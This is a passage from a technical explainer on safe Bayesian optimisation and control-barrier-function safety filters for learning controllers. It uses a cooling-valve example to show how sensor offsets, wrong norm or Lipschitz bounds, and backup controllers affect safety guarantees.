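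A function has a large norm if it takes large values or changes a lot between parameters that the model treats as similar. If two neighbouring parameters have a correlation of 0.9, a function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.03, but one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 4.5.

The limit on the norm, B, directly sets how cautious the learner is. On each side of the estimate, the interval must extend by this number of standard deviations:

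B + 4σ · √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here σ is the spread of the noise, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and γ measures how much the trials so far could have revealed. In the valve example the margin is 5.7 °C when the valve is fully open, so the norm must be at least 5.7. After the first trial, the interval at 0.5 would then extend at least 1.1 °C on either side, instead of 0.39 °C. The learner would have to repeat that trial several times before it could certify any new opening.

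### A quadrotor tunes itself

For their robot experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used intervals of two standard deviations and dropped the slope limit L. The learner certified any parameter whose whole interval lay above zero. The robot was a small quadrotor (a four-rotor helicopter), and overhead cameras measured its position. In each five-second trial, the quadrotor had to move one metre sideways.

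The learner first tuned two gains, within a range that included values certain to crash the quadrotor. After 30 trials it had found a fast, smooth response, and no trial had fallen below the minimum performance. The team then switched to a more complex controller and again defined safety only as good enough performance, now measured by position error. The learner classified increasingly aggressive settings as safe until the quadrotor crashed badly. High gains had amplified the measurement noise, but the position error did not show this. When the team added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on rotation speed, the learner stopped before exceeding it.

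In a further test, the quadrotor flew in a circle. The learner reused what it had learned at 1 metre per second to raise the speed safely to 1.8 metres per second. At that speed, the best parameters only just satisfied the limit on tracking error. This is common because performance often keeps improving right up to a safety limit. A small error in measuring the limit can then make the final choice unsafe.

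### A limit that engineers cannot supply

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, object that the guarantee rarely applies in practice. As far as they know, every earlier implementation had replaced the theorem's interval with a fixed number of standard deviations, usually two, three or four. They tested the consequences on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, with 10,000 runs per function. The table also includes LoSBO, their own alternative. Performance is the share of the distance from the safety limit to the best possible value that was covered.

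| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 68% | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 91% |

On the worst function, the usual shortcut led to an unsafe trial in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs, and setting the norm too low did so in 1,338. The averages are much lower, which may explain why the shortcut has worked on real robots. But an engineer can't tell beforehand whether a plant resembles the worst function, and SafeOpt is meant for plants where even one failure is unacceptable.

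Doubling the norm to be safe left the learner unable to start in two-thirds of the runs. It is also unclear how large a norm would be large enough. Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found none that turns practical knowledge of a plant into a number. They tell control engineers that it is currently impossible to derive a reliable limit from ordinary engineering knowledge.

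LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, certifies parameters without using the norm or the Gaussian process. For the valve, its rule would be

measured drop − E − L · |a − a′| ≥ 4.3 °C

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which safe parameter to try next, so a poor model wastes trials without endangering the plant. The price is that LoSBO has no proof that it will explore well, although it did in the tests.

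An engineer could derive L from physics or a detailed simulation, for example from the greatest cooling that the coil's design allows. But *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) argues that L and E are usually unknown too. Fiedler and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their tests by calculating L from each function and adding 10%. Setting L too low is dangerous. If the engineer sets it to 5 for the valve, with E at 0.2 °C, a reading of 5 °C at an opening of 0.5 certifies every opening down to 0.4 as safe, but at 0.4 the air cools by only 4 °C and the equipment overheats.

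### Estimating the limit from data

PACSBO keeps SafeOpt's rule but estimates the norm during the search. A neural network makes a first estimate. The software then generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements so far and checks that the estimate exceeds their average norm by a safety allowance. For an example function with a norm of 1, the method required an estimate of at least 5.71 after five measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The learner therefore tries a narrow range of parameters at first and a wider range as the data accumulate.

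This works only if the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate this condition, especially if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the software draws its random functions from too narrow a range.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, improved the norm estimate and proved that the resulting search is safe. They also estimated separate norms for small regions around the tested parameters, because a plant often behaves most irregularly in unsafe regions that the learner never visits. The method tuned two controller gains for balancing a real pendulum upright on a rotating arm, with no failures in 30 trials.

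Their proof assumes that the real function's norm and those of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. As they point out, nobody has access to the process that produced the real function, so this is in effect an assumption about what kinds of function are likely. The engineer now has to guess a recipe for the random functions instead of guessing the norm. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice, but the team had generated those functions by a similar recipe. The guarantee is also modest at the settings they used. With 99% confidence, the probability that every trial is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

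*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) avoids all assumptions about the safety function by accepting some unsafe trials. The engineer chooses what share of trials may be unsafe, such as 5%. The software widens the intervals after each violation and narrows them a little after each safe trial, which keeps the share at or below the target. This method suits only plants that can survive an occasional violation.

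### What a sensor offset does to the safe set

None of these methods has information about the safety margin beyond its measurements and the engineer's assumptions. If the sensor has a constant offset b, each measured margin is g(a) + b plus noise. The Gaussian process passes on nearly the whole offset, 96% of it at the tested opening after one trial of the valve and more after further trials. The lower end of the interval rises with it, so SafeOpt's rule becomes approximately

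ℓ(a) + b − L · |a − a′| ≥ 0

where ℓ(a) is the lower end that a correct sensor would have given. The learner keeps widening the safe set until ℓ(a) has fallen to −b instead of 0. With plenty of data, ℓ(a) approaches the true margin, so the edge of the certified set is where the true margin is −b. The boundary has shifted by exactly the size of the offset.

For the valve, an offset of 1 °C moves the boundary from a drop of 4.3 °C (an opening of 0.43) to a drop of 3.3 °C (an opening of 0.33). Smaller openings use less water, so the learner moves towards that boundary and recommends a setting close to it. The offset violates the assumption that measurement errors average to zero, so the theorem no longer applies, even if the engineer knows the norm exactly.

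More data makes this worse. The table gives the smallest temperature drop the learner would eventually accept if it took the same number of readings at every opening, each with noise of 1 °C, and used intervals of two standard deviations. For simplicity, the figures exclude what the model infers from neighbouring openings.

| Readings at each opening | Sensor correct | Sensor reads 1 °C too high |
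|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 °C (no new openings) | 4.3 °C |
| 25 | 4.7 °C | 3.7 °C |
| 100 | 4.5 °C | 3.5 °C |
| 10,000 | 4.32 °C | 3.32 °C |

With four readings, the allowance for noise is 1 °C, which happens to cancel the sensor's offset. As readings accumulate, the interval narrows around the wrong value and the allowance becomes too small to cancel the offset. With a correct sensor, the same narrowing would save water safely.

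An offset in the other direction is easier to notice. If the sensor reads 1 °C too low, the drop at 0.5 appears to be 4 °C, which contradicts the engineer's knowledge that 0.5 is safe. A sensor that reads too high produces no such contradiction, but if the engineer also knew that the true drop at 0.5 was 5 °C, a reading of 6 °C would reveal the fault. The learner could repeat this check throughout the search, although dirt on the coil could hide an offset by reducing the real drop at the same time.

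### Allowing for the offset in advance

LoSBO stays safe despite an offset if the engineer makes E large enough. Its proof requires only that no error exceeds E, so the errors need not average to zero. Suppose the valve's sensor might read up to 1 °C too high and averaging keeps the noise within 0.2 °C, so the engineer sets E to 1.2 °C. With the full offset and no noise, the learner stops at a true drop of 4.5 °C, which is safe. When the sensor is working properly, the same E makes the learner accept only openings that cool the air by at least 5.5 °C, so it can't explore from 0.5. The valve then stays at 0.5 and cools the air by 0.7 °C more than the equipment needs.

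In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the largest possible noise. They did this to avoid false alarms, since a noisy reading can make a safe trial near the limit look unsafe. This value would also have covered a constant offset as large as the largest noise.

A measurement error larger than E can permanently add unsafe parameters to LoSBO's safe set, because the set never shrinks. Suppose E is 0.2 °C and a software restart makes the sensor report in degrees Fahrenheit during one trial at 0.5. The reading is 9.0, and with L = 12, LoSBO adds every opening within (9 − 0.2 − 4.3)/12, or 0.375, of 0.5 to the safe set. The set now extends down to 0.125, where the air cools by only 1.25 °C, and later correct readings remove none of these openings. The original SafeOpt also relies on a set that never shrinks. The version used on the quadrotor recalculates the set after each trial,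 so correct readings can eventually fix it, but the learner may already have tried an unsafe parameter by then.

A change in the plant can make the safe set wrong even if every reading was accurate. If the learner settles on an opening of 0.44 with a clean coil, and dirt later reduces the coil's strength from 10 to 8, the temperature drop falls from 4.4 °C to about 3.5 °C. Berkenkamp and colleagues let the safe set depend on outside conditions, such as a robot's battery level, but the software has to measure those conditions.

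The method by Zhang and colleagues reacts to violations, so it needs a sensor that can detect them. With the 1 °C offset, the sensor reads 5 °C in a trial at 0.4. The software counts the trial as safe and narrows the intervals slightly, although the equipment overheated. For noisy measurements, the method requires a known limit on how often large errors occur, and it does not account for an offset that the limit does not allow for.

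### When nobody can observe the safety margin

Sometimes even a perfect sensor can't measure the safety margin. An operator may require a new valve policy to cool almost as well as the old one would have done on the same day, but the valve can follow only one policy at a time. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, address this problem, mainly with medical trials in mind, where a patient who receives a new drug does not also receive the standard one. They build on the method by Zhang and colleagues and replace the missing result with a cautious estimate. The safety margin becomes

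measured result of the new policy − U + tolerance

where U is a value that the old policy's result would probably not have exceeded. To find U, the software trains a predictor on part of the old policy's records and measures its errors on the rest. If the engineer accepts a 1% chance that U is too low, the software adds an allowance to each prediction large enough to cover 99% of those errors. To keep the total rate of violations below 5%, it then aims for about 4% in the trials themselves.

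In tests on a chemical-reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, the method stayed within its permitted rate, and only a few of the violations it flagged were real. The guarantee assumes that the old records, reweighted if necessary, are representative of new cases. If the software has to estimate several quantities, or the tolerance is small, the learner may keep returning to the old policy.

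When the software compares two policies, a constant sensor offset cancels if it is present in the measurements of both. Suppose the old policy cools the air by 5 °C, the allowance is 0.3 °C and the tolerance is 0.5 °C. If the sensor has read 1 °C too high since before the records began, U is 6.3. When a new policy really cools the air by 4 °C, the sensor reads 5 °C, which gives a margin of −0.8 °C, and the software correctly counts a violation. But if the offset appears after the software has calculated U, then U is still 5.3 and the same reading gives a margin of +0.2 °C, so the software accepts a policy that cools the air by 1 °C less than the old one.

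## Do limits on actions and backup controllers still work when the sensor is wrong?

A limit on actions applies to each command just before it reaches the plant, so it works with any policy, including one that training on bad data has made worse. Some limits depend only on the command, so a broken sensor can't affect them. Others depend on the state of the plant, so enforcing them requires a sensor reading.

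### Limits that need no measurement

The simplest limits restrict the command to a range and cap its change per step, as Lazic and colleagues did for the fans and valves in Google's data centre. Suppose the cooling valve must stay at least 0.43 open. A clean coil then always cools the air by at least 4.3 °C, even if a 5 °C sensor offset has pushed the estimate E to 100 and the policy outputs an opening of 0.05.

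Limiting the valve to a change of 0.05 per cycle protects against a single spike. A spike to 25 °C raises E to 50 and the policy outputs an opening of 0.1, but the valve moves only from 0.5 to 0.45. The air still cools by 4.5 °C, and the next reading returns E to 10. If the fault lasts, the valve reaches 0.4 one cycle later and the equipment overheats.

Neither limit guarantees enough cooling. If dirt halves the coil's strength, an opening of 0.43 cools the air by only about 2.2 °C. The step limit also slows the response, because the valve now has to open fully but can move only 0.05 per cycle. That takes ten cycles, or 50 minutes if a cycle lasts five minutes.

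### How a safety filter corrects a command

To keep the temperature drop itself above 4.3 °C, the software has to predict what each command will do. Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula h that gives the safety margin in each state of the plant. The safe set contains every state where h is zero or more. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists cruise control, keeping aircraft inside a permitted area and docking spacecraft among the applications.

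In each cycle, the filter takes the learner's command, predicts the next state and checks whether

h(next state) ≥ (1 − s) · h(present state)

The number s, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the plant may lose in one cycle. If h starts at zero or above, the condition keeps it there. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that with s = 1, the filter only requires the next state to be safe, while a small s makes it intervene early. The filter passes the learner's command unchanged if it meets the condition and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does.

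In the version of the valve where the air responds gradually, the next drop is 0.5y + 5u, where y is the present drop and u the opening. The margin is h = y − 4.3. With s = 1, the condition becomes

u ≥ 0.86 − 0.1y

The valve must therefore open by at least 0.36 when the drop is 5 °C. If the learner outputs 0.3, the filter sends 0.36 instead, and the next drop is exactly 4.3 °C. With s = 0.2, the filter would send about 0.47 and the drop would fall only to 4.86 °C.

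The designer has to choose h so that every safe state has at least one valid command. For a car following another vehicle, *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses the distance between them minus 1.8 times the car's speed. At 24 metres per second, the car must stay at least 43 metres behind. Distance alone is not enough, because a fast car may be too close to brake in time.

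### A margin for measurement error

The filter uses a sensor reading in its calculation, but its condition must hold for the true state. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) starts from this problem. If the valve's sensor reads 1 °C too high, a true drop of 5 °C appears as 6 °C and the filter accepts an opening of 0.26. The filter predicts a drop of 4.3 °C, but the air cools by only 3.8 °C.

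One remedy comes from *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), which requires the command to be safe for every state that could have produced the reading. If the sensor reads z and its error is at most δ, the true drop could be as low as z − δ. The condition for the valve becomes

u ≥ 0.86 − 0.1z + 0.1δ

An error bound of 1 °C therefore adds 0.1 to the minimum opening. The table shows how far the air temperature drops before settling if badly wrong sensor readings cause the learner to keep commanding a closed valve.

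| Protection | Sensor correct | Sensor 1 °C too high | Sensor 3 °C too high | Coil at half strength, sensor correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum opening of 0.43 | 4.3 °C | 4.3 °C | 4.3 °C | 2.2 °C |
| Filter without a margin | 4.3 °C | 3.8 °C | 2.8 °C | 2.9 °C |
| Filter with a margin for 1 °C | 4.8 °C | 4.3 °C | 3.3 °C | 3.2 °C |

An error of 3 °C exceeds the bound, so the guarantee no longer applies and the equipment overheats. The last column shows a different failure, in which the readings are correct but the filter still uses the clean coil's strength to predict the next drop. Updating the filter's model from data would fix this, but a faulty sensor could then make the model wrong too.

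A larger error bound δ would cover larger faults, but once δ exceeds 1.4 °C, the filter overrides the correct opening of 0.5 even when the sensor works.

Which direction of error is dangerous also depends on the filter's settings. With s = 0.2 and no margin, a sensor that reads 1 °C too *low* can let the drop decrease to 2.8 °C. The filter calculates from these readings that the plant has already left the safe set, and the condition then requires only a gradual return.

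Later work reduces the effect of large errors or accounts for actuator limits. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) aims to keep the plant in the original safe set when the error bound is small and in a somewhat larger set when it is not, using a filter. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shrinks the set allowed for the estimated state so that the true state stays safe despite limited actuator strength. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. The engineer still needs a valid description of the error before the fault occurs.

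### Noise that depends on the state

A fixed error bound can be wasteful if a sensor is accurate in some states and poor in others. Walia and colleagues therefore modelled an error that grows with the measured quantity. Their simulated sensor read 10% high on average, with some random variation. The filter estimated the state and its uncertainty, and required a 99.9% probability of staying within the limit.

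In the first test, a controller tried to move an object to position 6, although the limit was 5. With the new filter, the object reached 4.96. With an older filter, which assumed that the noise had a fixed size and averaged zero, it reached only 4.64, because the sensor made it appear closer to the limit than it was. Neither filter let the object cross the limit in 100 runs. The older filter's error was safe here because it stopped the object early, but at a lower limit, such as the valve's minimum drop, a reading that was too high would have been dangerous.

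The second test used a simulated vehicle on a winding path. About 14% of the runs with the older filter failed, while none failed with the new one. The older filter's tracking error was about ten times the new filter's, yet its calculated uncertainty was less than half as large.

The new filter could allow for the systematic error in the readings because its model included the correct average error of 10%. The test therefore did not cover an unexpected sensor fault. If the sensor had started to read 25% high during the run, the same filter would have corrected for too little.

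### Cameras in fog and rain

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) came closer to testing a sensor fault. It simulated a car that used neural networks to find the lane and the vehicle ahead in camera images. The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect information, the car was safe in all 54 combinations. With the neural networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather and left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45.

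To correct these errors, the team drove the simulated car for three hours in 20 weather conditions and recorded about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states. They trained another network to use the perceived state to predict a set of states the car might really be in. During a drive, the software chose the riskiest state in that set, such as the shortest plausible distance to the vehicle ahead, and passed it to the ordinary controller.

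This correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe drives safe. The trips took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect information, so the car was not safe merely because it crawled or stopped. In the 12 remaining failures, the true state fell outside the predicted set at some point, which broke the main assumption of the safety proof. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

Fog and rain cause real perception errors, often systematic ones, so this is stronger evidence than a test with random noise. But the correction network had trained on many kinds of bad weather, and the camera itself never failed. A misaligned camera could produce errors unlike any in the training data.

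### When no command passes the filter

A filter can also have no valid commands because its model is too uncertain. Suppose the drop is 4.5 °C and the valve's strength b is known only to lie between 2 and 8. In the worst case, even a fully open valve gives a next drop of 2.25 + 2 = 4.25 °C, so no command passes.

Capone and colleagues let the controller explore only in this situation, to restore safety rather than improve performance. It tries the command that could improve safety the most if the uncertain model turned out favourably. Here, it opens the valve fully. The next drop is 7.25 °C, so the controller learns that b is 5, and the filter has valid commands again.

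In simulations, the filter needed no further exploration after about six seconds on a cruise-control system and about two seconds on a quadrotor. Both systems stayed safe in these runs, but the software sampled up to 100,000 times a second. At lower rates some runs failed, though fewer than when the controller explored at random. The proof also requires a known limit on the norm of the plant's equations, the quantity that engineers could not supply for SafeOpt.

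These experiments tested an unknown model with random noise but no sensor failures. Capone and colleagues assume that the controller has the plant's correct current state, so an offset in the state it receives would cause errors in both the filter and the exploration.

### Handing over to a backup

Most methods switch to a backup controller when the learner's command is unsafe and no small correction would make it safe. In *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a supervisor that searches for the command closest to the learner's that is safe under every disturbance up to a known size. If there is none, a simpler controller takes over. The supervisor comes after the learner in the loop, so the learner can explore, and engineers don't have to redesign the supervisor whenever the policy changes. Fang and colleagues prove that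 the plant always stays within its limits if a safe command exists at the start.

The proof covers disturbances to the plant but relies on the plant's true state. If a sensor reads too high, the supervisor may never switch to the backup controller. The backup may also fail, because it normally reads the same sensor. A backup that always sets the valve to 0.5 would not need the sensor, but the supervisor might still fail to switch to it.

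Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a safety budget to decide when to switch to a conservative policy. The software adds the penalty for past unsafe behaviour to a pessimistic prediction of future penalties, assuming that the conservative policy takes over after the next command. If the total reaches the budget, the conservative policy takes over immediately. The team tested the method in simulation and on real hardware. For the valve, the penalty might be the number of degrees by which the drop falls short of 4.3 °C. With an offset of +1 °C, the recorded penalty would stay at zero until the true drop fell below 3.3 °C.

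### Recovery policies and falls

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated robots a separate recovery policy. It takes over when a robot's height or tilt leaves a chosen region and tries to bring the robot back upright. The region starts small and grows during training. The table compares SafeExplorer's falls with those of PPO without a recovery policy.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with recovery | Reduction if falls while training the recovery policy also count |
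|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 3,899 | 15 | 21 times |
| Four-legged "Ant" | 37,600 | 866 | 2.0 times |
| Unitree Go1 (four-legged) | 17,458 | 830 | 2.8 times |

The last column matters if the recovery policy also has to learn on the real robot. If it can learn in a simulator, the larger reductions are more relevant, provided the policy still works on the real robot.

The researchers also added random noise to every action of the two-legged runner, including those from the recovery policy. In these runs, which used a larger region, the runner fell 164 times on average without noise, and 182, 388 and 1,659 times with noise of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. Results varied so much between runs that the difference between 164 and 182 is not reliable. At 0.20, the noise was about as large as the recovery policy's own actions.

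This experiment resembles a faulty motor more than a faulty sensor, because the noise changed the robot's actions and not its readings. An offset in the tilt sensor could instead make the recovery policy take over too late on one side and then steer the robot towards a tilted position.

A backup can also be too weak to help. On the Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. On another simulated robot, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO without a recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training.

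### What a filter does to the training data

A filter makes the command the plant receives different from the one the learner chose. If the valve controller records the wrong command, the filter can spoil its learning.

In the example of the spike to 25 °C, with the limit of 0.05 per cycle, the chosen opening is 0.1, but the valve moves only to 0.45 and the air cools by 4.5 °C. If the controller divides this drop by the applied opening, it gets E = 10 and recovers. If it divides by the chosen opening, it gets E = 45 and the next chosen opening is 0.11, so the valve closes further, to 0.4. The equipment then overheats for five cycles, although the sensor has worked correctly since the spike.

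A model of the plant therefore has to learn from the applied command, which Wendl and colleagues' software stores. Recording the chosen command can make sense for a reinforcement learner that treats the filter as part of its environment. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that an earlier method, Recovery RL, does this deliberately and consistently. It is safest to record both commands and which controller was active.

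Recovery policies may also cause the learner to get credit or blame for actions it did not choose. Daneshmand and colleagues leave the recovery policy's steps out of the calculation that adjusts the learner's action probabilities, but still count those steps' effect on the total reward. Removing this correction from two versions of the method increased falls on the Go1 by factors of 82 and 164. A separate term trains the learner to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

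The learner may also come to depend on its backup. Switching off the recovery policy after training cut the Go1's reward by about 11%, while the other two robots did about as well as before. An operator should therefore test the learner alone before removing a backup, even if the learner has stopped falling.

A filter also leaves gaps in the data. With a margin for 1 °C of sensor error, the valve's filter holds the drop at 4.8 °C or more when the sensor works, so the learner gets no data about drops between 4.3 and 4.8 °C. If the learner keeps requesting less than the filter allows, the filter may send the same opening every time, and the commands may no longer provide persistent excitation.

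*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a learner can explore despite such restrictions. Its controller only follows plans that stay safe and end in a known safe set under every plausible model of the plant. Among these plans, it picks one that would reach an informative state under at least one model. The controller learns from that state if the plant reaches it, and from the difference between prediction and outcome if it doesn't. With enough data, the controller can learn to use every safe policy connected to its starting policies by a continuous path of safe ones. Like SafeOpt, it cannot reach safe policies that have no such path to them.

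### Protection that does not share the fault

A safety filter that reads the learner's own sensor can fail when the learner does. Giving the filter a second sensor helps only if the two sensors do not fail for the same reason. If each of two thermometers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty on a given day, and the faults are independent, both are faulty on about one day in a million. If 5% of the faults come from a shared cause, such as a power supply or a software error, both are faulty on about one day in 20,000. The electrical disturbance on the X-15 was a shared cause.

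The safety sensor should therefore have its own wiring, power supply and software, and preferably measure something different. For the cooling valve, a thermometer on the equipment itself would be better than another sensor at the coil. It would detect overheating whether the cause was a false reading, a dirty coil or a failed pump.

Some protections work without software or an electronic sensor. A mechanical stop can prevent the valve from closing below 0.43, and a spring can open it if the power fails. A bimetallic switch has two bonded metal strips that expand by different amounts when heated, so they bend. At a set temperature, the bending opens a circuit and cuts power to the equipment. The learner cannot change that temperature, however bad its data are.

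Cutting the power works only where stopping is safe. It would protect a server but not its users' work, and a walking robot would fall over. An aircraft in flight needs a simpler controller that can take over. The changeover should not depend on a busy person the way it did on the X-15.

A cut-out can also fail unnoticed because it rarely operates, so technicians have to test it. When it does operate, the software should stop learning at once. If the equipment overheated while the sensor showed a normal 5 °C drop, someone has to check the sensor, the cooling system and the equipment before trusting the recent data.
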